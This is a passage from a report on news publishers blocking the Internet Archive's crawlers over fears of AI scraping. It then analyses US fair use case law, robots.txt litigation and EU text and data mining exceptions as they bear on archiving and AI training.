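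*The New York Times* followed at the end of 2025. It told Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, which means using technical barriers instead of only asking them to stay away. It also added one of the crawlers, archive.org_bot, to its robots.txt. Nieman Lab reported this in a January 2026 article that Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes at length. The Times had tried to keep archives out before. The Intercept (2023) reported that the paper's robots.txt had a rule against ia_archiver, although that name belonged to Alexa Internet's crawler. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group, dates the Times's instruction to the Archive to February 2026, so the paper may have blocked the crawler before contacting the Archive.

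*The Guardian* chose a narrower restriction. It checked its server logs to see who was collecting its articles and found that the Archive's crawler visited often. It then withdrew its content from the Archive's APIs, which let programs request data directly, and had its article pages filtered out of the Wayback Machine, though its home pages and topic pages still appear there. According to a summary of WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), *The Guardian* doesn't block the crawler. The Archive can therefore presumably go on copying and storing the articles, but readers will have trouble reaching them.

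The *Financial Times* blocks every bot that tries to collect its paywalled pages, including those of the Internet Archive, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, according to a Nieman Lab article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

The largest group of blocked sites belongs to USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, which owns more newspapers than any other US company. During 2025 it added two crawler names associated with the Archive to the robots.txt files of its papers. Some of its papers have also hidden their older captures. Anyone who looks up the *Des Moines Register* in the Wayback Machine, for example, sees a message that the address has been excluded.

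*The Atlantic* also blocks the Archive. Explaining the decision in an April 2026 video, its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" but said he worried about where its contents end up.

### How many sites

For its January article, Nieman Lab used the journalist Ben Welsh's database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news websites. The Archive had not answered when asked which crawlers it used, so the reporters searched for four crawler names that the tracking service Dark Visitors linked to it. They found 241 sites in nine countries that disallowed at least one of the four.

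USA Today Co. owned 87% of the sites with a block, or about 210. It also owned 18% of the whole database, also about 210 sites, so nearly all its papers on the list had a block. Only about 3% of the other 950 or so sites did. (Nieman Lab later gave the company's share as about 80%, which would raise the figure for everyone else to 5%.) In January, blocking was mostly one company's policy, so Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, could fairly say in Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), a podcast transcript, that very few news organisations had taken such measures.

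By May that was less true. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, counted 382 such sites in ten countries, 342 of them local. More than nine in ten of the 382 were American. Many belonged to five of the seven largest owners of US local newspapers: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The hedge fund Alden Global Capital owns the last two.

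heise's *Fighting AI training*, from a German technology news site, describes this as an increase of more than 50% in four months. Some of that increase came from a wider search. Between the two counts the reporters added the names of Heritrix, the Archive's crawling software, to their list, and they checked some robots.txt files that were not in Welsh's database. The arrival of whole newspaper chains is real, but nobody can work out the rate of growth from these two numbers.

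Both counts also measure what publishers ask for in robots.txt, which may differ from what they actually block. Graham told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine does not use crawlers called ia_archiver, ia_archiverbot or ia_archiver-web.archive.org. Deck and Tameez still counted the last of these because publishers disallow it believing it belongs to the Archive, but a site that names only that crawler does not block the Wayback Machine. A separate figure of 23 major news sites, from the AI-detection company Originality AI, has the same problem because it is based on rules against ia_archiverbot. Counts of robots.txt files also miss publishers that block the Archive only at the server or restrict it as *The Guardian* does.

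The May count appears to be the latest. *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (Lahiri, 2026), a Euronews article, gives a slightly different number, about 245 organisations. That number probably comes from adding four famous names to the 241, as The Next Web had done, although the 241 already included USA Today's papers.

### What the publishers want to protect

*The Guardian*'s Robert Hahn worried most about the API, calling it "an obvious place" for AI companies to "plug their own machines into". An API gives programs structured data, so they don't have to navigate web pages. Hahn accepted that the Wayback Machine itself was "less risky" because its contents are less well structured. "The Internet Archive tends to be good citizens," he said, as quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), which describes the problem as an unintended consequence of something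 done for good purposes.

The Times objected more broadly, to the Wayback Machine's "unfettered access to Times content". That objection covers human readers as well as AI companies, and human readers matter to a newspaper that depends on subscriptions. Like Common Crawl, the Wayback Machine may hold the full text of paywalled articles, and anyone can read it there for free. Publishers had this reason to dislike web archives long before anybody trained a language model. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Deck and Tameez that AI was only the latest cause of "a very old battle".

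Licensing gives publishers another reason to block the Archive. The Times has sued OpenAI and sold licences to others, and Reddit has sold access to its data to Google and others. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, argued on the Archive's podcast that the blocks are mainly a negotiating tactic. A publisher has less to sell AI companies if they can get its articles from the Archive. Masnick thinks the tactic is a mistake, but the reasoning holds even if no AI company has yet taken an article from the Archive.

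A copy from the Wayback Machine comes without a licence, though, so a company that wants to be legally safe still has to pay the publisher. The free copy lowers the price only if the company believes that it can lawfully train without permission or that nobody will find out, and a company could plausibly believe either.

In the video, which the Internet Archive quotes in its guidance on the blocks, Thompson of *The Atlantic* says that archived articles will reach the big AI companies and also "everybody who's building some kind of subsidiary AI". A publisher can negotiate with OpenAI or sue it, but it can't do either with thousands of small developers whose names it doesn't know.

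*The Baltimore Banner* blocked the Internet Archive because it worried that chatbots would "improperly cite" its work, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026). This concern is separate from AI training. A chatbot that answers from an archived copy may send the reader to the archive, so the newspaper loses the visit.

Some publishers may block the Archive without having any particular objection to it. Kendra Albert, a media lawyer who appeared on the same podcast as Masnick, suggested that a publisher's lawyers may find it simpler to refuse every bot than to explain in court why they let some in. Albert also pointed out that small sites often know only that crawlers are increasing their bandwidth bills, and lack the expertise to tell one crawler from another.

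### Whether AI companies take articles from the Archive

A newspaper cannot easily tell whether AI companies are taking its articles from the Wayback Machine, because those downloads go through the Archive's servers and don't appear in the newspaper's own logs. *The Guardian* could see the Archive's crawler visiting its site but not who later downloaded the copies, and it told Nieman Lab that it had documented no case of AI companies doing so. In May, Deck and Tameez wrote that no publisher had confirmed to them that an AI company had taken its content from the Wayback Machine.

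The Archive relies heavily on this. Its guidance calls the publishers' concerns "unfounded" and cites a radio interview with Deck in support. Deck said that publishers had acted pre-emptively and could point to no direct evidence, which is a narrower claim. The publishers' lack of evidence doesn't prove much, because the Archive has the relevant logs. Graham has not identified who sent the waves of automated requests that led to the restrictions of September 2026.

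"Times content on the Internet Archive is being used by AI companies," said Times spokesman Graham James, adding that this broke copyright law and helped them compete with the paper. The Next Web printed the statement, and Lahiri, drawing on that article, wrote as fact that AI companies were using the Archive's contents. But the Times named no company, and its January statement to Nieman Lab mentioned only access. The Times may have learned things through its lawsuit against OpenAI that it cannot publish, but so far the only public basis for the claim is the newspaper's own assertion.

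Reddit's account is firmer because Reddit said it had caught companies taking its data through the Archive. But Reddit also sells that data, so it had a commercial reason to block the Archive regardless of what it had found.

The evidence from training data is older. In 2023, *The Washington Post* analyzed C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, which helped train Google's T5 and Facebook's LLaMA, and found the Internet Archive among its sources. According to the Post's introduction, reproduced by beSpacific, the data came from 15 million websites. About a third could not be categorized, mostly because they had disappeared from the internet. The Post ranked the other 10 million by how many tokens each had supplied.

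C4 consists of Common Crawl's pages, so the Archive's material probably got there because Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, visited the Archive as it would any other website. In January 2026, archive.org's robots.txt file still blocked no crawlers and included a request to "crawl responsibly", according to a Nieman Lab article quoted in a reader's comment on Techdirt. A newspaper that blocks CCBot could therefore have its articles reach an AI company without anyone trying to evade the block, because the Archive copies the articles and CCBot collects the copies. Whether this has happened to many news articles is unknown.

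The Desk (2023) reported that 64 machines rented from Amazon's cloud service began requesting tens of thousands of files a second from the Archive one weekend in May 2023, and the whole site went down for about an hour. The files contained text that software had extracted from scanned books and documents, not news pages. The Archive blocked the machines twice and then publicly asked people to scrape respectfully. According to Graham, those responsible got in touch, apologised, stopped and made a donation.

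The evidence makes it likely that some AI companies have used archived pages, including some from news sites, but it doesn't suggest that the Wayback Machine has been a major source of news text for them. Until recently they had little need of it, because most newspapers' sites were open to any crawler. Each site that blocks crawlers makes its archived copies more attractive, so the publishers' fear may become better founded as more of them act on it.

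### Whether blocking keeps AI companies out

The Archive seems to be complying with the new robots.txt rules, and heise cites *El País* and *Le Monde* as examples. The Times also uses technical measures, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, so it doesn't rely on the Archive's compliance. Publishers still have to ask the Archive to exclude captures it already holds.

The studies described earlier suggest that some AI companies' crawlers obey robots.txt, chiefly those whose operators have promised to, although heise states without qualification that AI companies ignore it.

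Blocking the Archive may have the most effect on companies whose crawlers obey robots.txt. These crawlers stay off a newspaper's site when the newspaper asks, but they break no rule by fetching the same article from the Archive, whose own robots.txt lets them in.

A company that ignores robots.txt can take articles directly from a newspaper's site, so it needs archived copies only where the newspaper has a paywall or server block that works. The *Financial Times* therefore has something to gain from blocking the Archive, but a local paper with free articles and only robots.txt to protect them gains very little. A commenter on Techdirt's article who manages several websites wrote that AI crawlers had got round every defence by moving to new hosts and to home internet addresses. The commenter had blocked many things but not the Internet Archive, "because they're not the problem".

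Nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies obtained fewer of a publisher's articles after it blocked the Archive. Publishers would find this hard to measure for the same reason they cannot prove the scraping.

Blocking the Internet Archive, the one large archive that responds to publishers, also does not remove the demand for archived copies. Another commenter on Techdirt said that many sites are now archived by archive.today instead, an archive with unknown operators that ignores exclusion requests and bypasses paywalls.

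### What is lost

Of the pages Pew sampled from 2013, 38% had disappeared within ten years. The Archive's guidance on the blocks claims that the Wayback Machine has preserved "roughly 15% of those otherwise vanished pages", and Fight for the Future repeats the figure. This understates how many of the vanished pages the Archive has saved. In Sawood Alam's analysis, the source of the claim, the 15% is a share of all the addresses, live and dead. The Wayback Machine had saved roughly six in ten of the dead ones.

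Other archives would not fill the gap. WS-DL's *The Wayback Machine is now much larger than the sum of all* (2025) looked up a sample of addresses in many web archives. Apart from the Internet Archive and its Archive-It service, only four archives returned any copies. The paper concluded that if the Internet Archive failed, 95% of the pages it held would be lost.

Most publishers keep their own articles, and many sell access to them through databases that libraries subscribe to. A commenter on the Archive's blog asked why anybody should expect to get the same material free. One answer is that publishers sometimes lose their own material. Graham recounts a visit to *The New York Times* in spring 2026, after the block had begun, when a senior researcher said that the Wayback Machine had Times material that the paper could no longer find in its own archives.

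A publisher's own archive holds the version the publisher wants to keep. Someone who suspects that a newspaper has quietly changed a story needs a copy that the newspaper doesn't control. Newspapers rely on such copies when they investigate others. Brishti Basu, a freelance reporter, told Fight for the Future that the Vancouver police altered a press release after Basu reported on misleading statements in it, and then accused Basu of falsifying information. The Wayback Machine's copy settled the matter. According to Fight for the Future, which took the example from Wired, *USA Today* has published reporting that relied on the Wayback Machine while blocking the Archive from its own site.

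Archived copies matter most when a newspaper closes, and local papers are the most likely to close. More than 2,100 US newspapers have closed since 2004, by Techdirt's count. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in an area of New York State with little local news, depends on archived articles from papers that no longer exist or exist in name only. Graham says the Wayback Machine became the only place to read *Apple Daily* and another Hong Kong news outlet after they closed for political reasons.

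The harm is uneven. Legal deposit covers *Le Monde* and *The Guardian* whatever they block, but the US papers that make up more than 90% of Nieman Lab's count have no such protection. Masnick predicts that historians studying 2025 will find plenty of blogs and conspiracy sites in the archives but little of the Times. That goes too far if the Times survives with its archive intact, but it may prove accurate for a county newspaper.

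### The campaign, and one compromise

Fight for the Future organised two letters in 2026. The first, signed by working journalists, thanks the Archive without attacking the publishers. It had just over 100 signatures in April and 275 by June. The second, from the public, calls on the leaders of *The Atlantic*, *The New York Times* and *USA Today* to let the Wayback Machine keep preserving their journalism. Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 people had signed the second letter by 9 June, and argues that having stories in an independent archive helps a news outlet resist pressure to delete them.

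On social media, J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, said of the blocks: "This absolutely sucks. It's also rational." Many signatories might agree. Fight for the Future concedes less to the publishers and calls their fear "purely theoretical".

None of the three publishers appears to have changed its policy by December 2026. The Archive says it is talking to many news publishers. In the podcast, Graham described steps to reduce bulk access to material from particular news organisations, and said the Archive had worked out some of these steps with the organisations. They include switching off some Wayback Machine functions for those organisations' pages, in addition to the general rate limits and monitoring.

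The Archive is also helping newsrooms preserve their own work. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that the Archive worked with the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, and the association Investigative Reporters and Editors to teach a first group of 33 outlets how to plan an archive. The project aims to reach 300 by the end of 2027. This should save articles that would otherwise be lost when a small paper changes its software, but people outside the paper will have no copy to check against unless the paper lets the Archive copy its site.

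The best-documented compromise is still the one *The Guardian* and the Archive implemented together. Programs can no longer collect the newspaper's articles through the API, but the record survives if the crawler continues to copy them. The arrangement disadvantages people who need to see an old *Guardian* article today, including reporters trying to show that it has changed. Published accounts of the arrangement give no date on which the articles will become visible again.

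The website manager who commented on Techdirt's article suggested that publishers could give the Archive a private feed of everything they publish, under an embargo, so that researchers could read it later. The commenter had already made similar arrangements with a few academics. A delay like the year in Norway's newspaper contract would protect current news, but it would do less for a publisher that hopes to sell its back catalogue to AI companies, since those companies would be buying the old articles.

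## Whether fair use in the United States covers archiving and AI training

A US publisher that objects to an archive can block its crawler, or it can sue. Its chances in court would depend mostly on fair use, for which the Copyright Act lists four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, compared with the whole
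- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

Judges weigh all four fair use factors, but purpose and market effect usually matter most. To assess purpose, they ask whether the use is transformative, a test that the Internet Archive's book lending failed. They also judge each use separately, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), so a copier may have a good defence for storing a work but a poor one for showing it to people.

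No US court has decided whether a web archive's copying, display or bulk supply of pages is fair use, so lawyers have to reason from cases about search engines, scanned books and media monitoring.

### Storing the page

News articles are published and mostly factual, which slightly favours the archive. But the archive copies each article in full, which normally counts against a copier. The federal appeals court in New York has twice excused full copying because the purpose required it.

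*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) concerned a database of more than ten million books scanned by university libraries. Anyone could search the text, but the results for books in copyright gave only the page numbers where a word appeared. The court held that this was fair use, because full-text search requires copying the whole book and a list of page numbers is no substitute for reading it. The court also let the libraries keep four copies in different places in case some were lost. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the court reached the same result for Google's scans of over 20 million books, although Google also displayed short extracts. Google withheld parts of every book, and after weeks of searching the plaintiffs' researchers could not recover more than 16% of any one book.

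The HathiTrust libraries also argued that copying books to preserve them was fair use, and the trial court agreed. The appeals court set that part of the ruling aside because nobody had shown that the authors who sued held the copyright in any book the libraries might be unable to replace. The authors later dropped the claim. The ruling web archives most need, on whether copying for preservation is fair use, has therefore been sought in an appeals court once, and that court did not decide the question.

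The Electronic Frontier Foundation says that the law protecting search and web archiving is "already well established". That is true of search, but the case for archiving relies on an analogy with search. The analogy is good as long as the archive only stores the page, because a copy that nobody reads takes no readers from the publisher.

### Showing it to readers

*Field v. Google* (2006) is the most helpful case for the Wayback Machine. Blake Field posted 51 of his own works on a website and sued Google for $2.55 million because its search results linked to a "cached" copy of each page. The federal trial court ruled for Google on several grounds, including fair use. It noted that cached copies let people read a page when the original was unreachable and see how a page had changed. People also use the Wayback Machine for these purposes.

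But Google kept each cached copy for only two or three weeks, and there was no market for Field's writing that the copies could harm. Field also chose not to add a tag to his pages that he knew would stop the caching, whereas a newspaper that blocks the Archive has acted to prevent copying.

*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is less helpful. TVEyes recorded about 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock, and its paying clients could search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal. The New York appeals court found that showing the clips was somewhat transformative but still not fair use, because clients could see nearly everything they wanted from Fox's broadcasts and Fox lost licence fees it might have charged. The Wayback Machine is free and run by a nonprofit, which would help its fair use defence, but it also shows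 whole works.

Showing a whole work can sometimes be fair use if it serves a different purpose from the original. Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describes a company that posted the complete text of privately written technical standards that lawmakers had adopted as law. The appeals court in Philadelphia agreed that the company would probably win on fair use, partly because it was giving the public access to the law. An archive could similarly argue that it gives the public access to the historical record. A newspaper would reply that its articles are not law and that it sells them.

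### Supplying pages in bulk

The Google Books ruling also bears on bulk access, because Google gave each library digital copies of the books that library had lent for scanning. The authors argued that the libraries might misuse the files. The court rejected this argument because each library could lawfully have made the scans itself and had promised by contract to use them lawfully.

The Internet Archive's research service, ARCH, somewhat resembles this arrangement, because users need permission from the library that built the collection. Common Crawl's service does not, because it gives its files to anyone, and the people who download them did not supply the pages. Common Crawl would have to argue that its users' purposes justify its own copying. A commercial copy shop made that argument in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), saying that the course packs it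 sold were for students' education, and lost. No court has ruled on the reverse situation, in which a noncommercial supplier like Common Crawl relies on the purposes of commercial AI users.

Publishers would cite *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), in which a New York trial court rejected Meltwater's claim to be a kind of search engine. Meltwater's subscribers clicked through to the original story less than 0.1% of the time, so the excerpts were replacing the articles. The Associated Press was already selling licences to similar services, so its loss was easy to see.

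Publicly releasing a dataset can also violate Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which forbids distributing copies knowing that someone has removed details such as the author's name or the copyright notice, if the distributor has reason to know that this will help infringement. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, alleged that OpenAI had published a sample of training data containing hundreds of its articles without those details. In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Stein (2025) let the claim go ahead, although Ziff Davis still has to prove it. Common Crawl's WARC files keep each page's full code, so bylines normally survive in them. Developers who strip the pages down and publish the result face a greater risk.

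### Training a model

Two judges in the same San Francisco federal court ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude models on books was fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude reproduced their work for users. Buying printed books, scanning them and destroying the paper was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a printed one. Downloading more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and had to destroy the pirated files. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

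In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which had also used pirated books, but only because the 13 authors had brought almost no evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

The first appeals ruling came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Ross, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 sample questions with graded answers to train it. They drew many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service write for each opinion. In an opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), the appeals court in Philadelphia held that copying 2,243 headnotes was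 not fair use and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the court's reasons. Ross used Westlaw's headnotes to build a tool that helped people find law, which was also Westlaw's purpose for them. Ross wanted to replace Westlaw, whereas Google's scans could lead readers to buy the books. Ross also didn't need the headnotes, because it could have written its questions from the roughly ten million free court opinions it had. The court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

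The three decisions disagree on points that matter to news publishers:

| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the training transformative? | Yes, exceedingly | Yes, highly | Minimally at best |
| Do lost fees for AI training licences count as harm? | No | No | Yes |
| Does a flood of competing new works count as harm? | No | Yes, with evidence | Did not arise, as Ross's tool wrote nothing |
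| Does it matter how the developer got its copies? | Yes, as a separate infringement | Only in light of what it did with them | Improper access counted against Ross, if good faith matters at all |

The disagreement about licence fees may be the most important for newspapers. Chhabria thought counting them was circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair. The Philadelphia court found that a market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing", as Mills quotes it, and that this market counted even though Thomson Reuters had not sold such licences to others. Newspapers have a better case on this point than Thomson Reuters did, since several already have contracts with AI companies.

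The court stressed that Ross's tool did not generate text. *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists other differences from the suits against OpenAI and Meta, such as the low creativity of headnotes and the direct competition between the two products. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, treats the ruling as a warning to the whole AI industry, whereas Authors Alliance, in the title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls it "a disservice to fair use". The law professor Matthew Sag had criticized the trial court's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), arguing that the judge had let market harm decide the question of purpose. That criticism also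 has some force against the appeal ruling, which relies on Ross's wish to compete when assessing both purpose and market harm.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware and can be sued there, which gives publishers some choice of court.

### Whether a copy from an archive is lawfully obtained

*Bartz* is why indirect access could matter legally. If training is fair use but pirating the books is not, a developer needs a lawful source as well as a fair purpose. No court has decided whether an AI company lawfully obtains a newspaper's articles by copying them from the Wayback Machine after the newspaper has blocked its crawler.

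The Archive's right to hold the articles doesn't extend to anyone who copies them from the Archive, because fair use is judged separately for each use. The Archive cannot license the articles either, because it does not own the copyright in them. Its terms limit visitors to scholarship and research, but a company that breaks those terms breaches an agreement with the Archive, not with the newspaper.

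The company would say that the Wayback Machine is nothing like a pirate site, because it is a recognised library, it removes pages when owners ask, and the newspaper itself put the articles on the open web. Alsup objected to Anthropic taking books that it could have "purchased or otherwise accessed lawfully", but there was nothing to pay for an article that anyone could read free of charge.

That answer is much weaker for a subscriber-only article, or for one that the newspaper sells to AI developers. The company has then used the archive to get for free what it could have bought, which looks more like piracy. The company's conduct might also matter. Ross employees had tried to get into Westlaw by posing as other kinds of customer, and the appeals court said that this counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. A developer that turned to an archive because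 a publisher had refused it could face the same criticism.

Other judges may care less about where the copies came from. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries in light of their final purpose, training. The U.S. Copyright Office took a middle position in its 2025 study of AI training, advising that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against a developer but not decide the case. Under any of these approaches, old captures of free pages are probably the safest archived news to train on, and captures of paywalled pages the riskiest.

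Alsup allowed Anthropic to keep its scanned books because it had bought each one and destroyed the paper copy. A company that downloads archived pages has bought nothing, so it could not use that reasoning to justify keeping them indefinitely for purposes it has not yet chosen. Publishers might make the same argument against archives, which also keep permanent general collections, although a nonprofit that preserves pages for the public has a far better reason to keep them than Anthropic had.

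### robots.txt in court

Courts have had to consider robots.txt in two ways, as a possible source of permission and as a possible lock.

*Field* and *Meltwater* reached different results on whether an owner's silence permits copying because the owners differed in what they knew and wanted. The *Field* court found that Field had in effect licensed Google's copying, because he knew how to refuse it, had a robots.txt file that admitted all crawlers, and understood how Google would interpret his silence. The *Meltwater* court refused to infer a licence from the absence of a block. A licence needs some meeting of minds between the owner and the copier, and treating silence as consent would make owners responsible for preventing infringement when the copier ought to show that its use is lawful. Few newspapers today resemble Field in these respects, so an archive should not count on an implied licence.

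Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis said that OpenAI's crawler had broken this rule by ignoring robots.txt. Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler needs no key or password to fetch a page that robots.txt disallows, and it does not disable anything by ignoring the file. Three days later Stein refused to let Ziff Davis try again with further allegations about industry practice.

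Ziff Davis relied on the Healthcare Advocates ruling, but Stein noted that the Wayback Machine's software enforced robots.txt at the time of that case, and that the earlier court had warned against treating its decision as a general rule.

*Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling covers only section 1201. The ruling does not settle whether ignoring the file could support a claim for trespass or unauthorised computer access, though a scraper would certainly cite its line about the grass in defence. Ignoring robots.txt is also no defence to ordinary copyright infringement.

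Section 1201 may therefore better protect publishers that use passwords or server blocks. It might also apply to a scraper that gets around an archive's own defences, for instance by spreading requests over thousands of addresses to avoid a rate limit. Reddit made a comparable argument in October 2025, when it sued several scraping companies for allegedly evading Google's protections to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results. It is doubtful, however, that a rate limit counts as an access control, because it admits everyone and only restricts how often they visit.

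### The exceptions for libraries and researchers

Section 108 of the Copyright Act gives libraries and archives some certainty, but it suits paper better than websites. A qualifying library may make up to three copies of a published work to replace one that is damaged, deteriorating, lost or stolen. It must first look for an unused replacement at a fair price, and it may not make the digital copies available outside its premises. This exception is for replacing a copy the library already had, whereas a web archive needs to make its first copy with a crawler.

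Section 108 lets libraries record television news programmes and lend a limited number of copies, but it has no equivalent for news websites. In 2008 a study group convened by the Library of Congress and the Copyright Office recommended a new exception that would have let libraries capture publicly available web pages unless the owner opted out, with no opt-out for government and political sites. Congress has not enacted the exception. Section 108 expressly leaves fair use intact, so an archive that falls outside the section can still rely on fair use.

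University researchers have an exemption for text and data mining, but it excuses them only from section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant such exemptions for three years at a time, first granted this one in 2021 at the request of Authors Alliance and others. It lets researchers at nonprofit universities break the locks on e-books and films to analyse them by computer. The university must own its copies or have a licence with no time limit, and must keep them secure. Researchers may look at the works themselves only to check their findings. In October 2024 the Librarian renewed the exemption until October 2027 and made it easier for universities to work together.

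The exemption does little for work on web archives. Archived pages that anyone can open have no digital lock to break, and a newspaper subscription is rarely permanent enough to qualify. The exemption does not cover AI companies. For a university, it removes liability only for breaking the lock, and whether the copying is lawful still depends on fair use. A researcher counting words in old articles has a much easier fair use case than a company building a chatbot.

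### What *The New York Times v. OpenAI* may decide

The largest pending case concerns news. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that in September the parties asked Stein, who is also handling the Ziff Davis suit, to decide fair use without a trial. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that news publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The US government supports the fair use defence, and the publishers' trade associations oppose it. Stein appears not to have ruled by early December.

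The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. If Stein accepts that distinction, using archived pages in a chatbot's live answers would be riskier than training on them, because an answer that repeats a page can replace a visit to the newspaper's site.

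The Times did not sue Common Crawl, so Stein could rule on training without deciding whether Common Crawl's collection was lawful. The Ziff Davis complaint touches on this by alleging that OpenAI took articles both from the publisher's websites and from "existing pools of scraped website content". Stein could treat such a pool like any other source, follow *Bartz* by asking whether its copies were lawful, or find that he need not decide the question.

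Rightsholders keep bringing new cases, including eight AI copyright suits in November 2026 alone (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*). A publisher that sues an AI developer could win large damages or a licence, but suing an archive offers little money and risks a judgment that archiving is fair use, which would protect every other archive too.

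## Data mining exceptions in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the United States, a developer who copies archived articles cannot be sure the copying was fair use until a court rules on it. European legislators have tried to settle the question in advance with copyright exceptions that set out who may mine text and data and on what conditions. The European Union's exceptions are in its 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, which member states had to write into national law by June 2021. The United Kingdom, which had left the EU by then, kept its own narrower exception from 2014.

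### Three exceptions in the 2019 directive

The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Two of its articles cover mining and a third covers preservation.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 | Article 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies | Cultural heritage institutions |
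| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose | Preservation |
| Which works | Works to which they have lawful access | Works that are lawfully accessible | Works permanently in their collections |
| Can the owner refuse? | No | Yes, by reserving the right | No |
| How long they may keep the copies | As long as research needs them, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them | No fixed limit |

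Cultural heritage institutions include archives, and libraries and museums that are open to the public. Research organisations are universities and other bodies that do research on a non-profit basis, reinvest their profits in it, or have a public-interest task from the state. Lawful access covers pages that are free to read online and pages a library subscribes to. Publishers cannot override the rights in Article 3 by contract, but they may protect the security of their servers.

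Under Article 4, the owner must make the reservation expressly and in an appropriate way. For material on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable, and the directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. A reservation against mining does not affect other uses.

Articles 3 and 4 permit only copying, so they don't let an archive show a page to the public or hand WARC files to strangers. Article 6, like the American exception for libraries, lets an institution duplicate what it already holds but does not authorise the first capture. A national library can acquire a web page through legal deposit and then use Article 6 to keep copying it. An archive without that power needs another legal basis for the capture, and EU law has no general rule like fair use. A library could probably crawl websites under Article 3 if it did so for research and kept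 the copies for that purpose, but it could not use them to run a public Wayback Machine.

### The AI Act's duty on model providers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must cover identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4, including through "state-of-the-art technologies". Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model.

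The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine providers. It also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise that crawlers run by them or for them will follow robots.txt and not get around paywalls. An earlier draft would also have asked them to find out whether third-party datasets came from crawlers that obeyed robots.txt. The final version left that out, so signatories promise much less about files they download from an archive than about pages they collect themselves.

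### A photographer against a dataset

The leading European case on these exceptions involves LAION-5B, a free dataset published by the German non-profit association LAION. Each of its 5.85 billion entries contains a link to an image on the web and a description of the image, and developers use the dataset to train image generators. The law professor Pesch (2025), who published a translation of the first judgment with a commentary, calls that judgment probably the first European court decision on data mining for machine learning.

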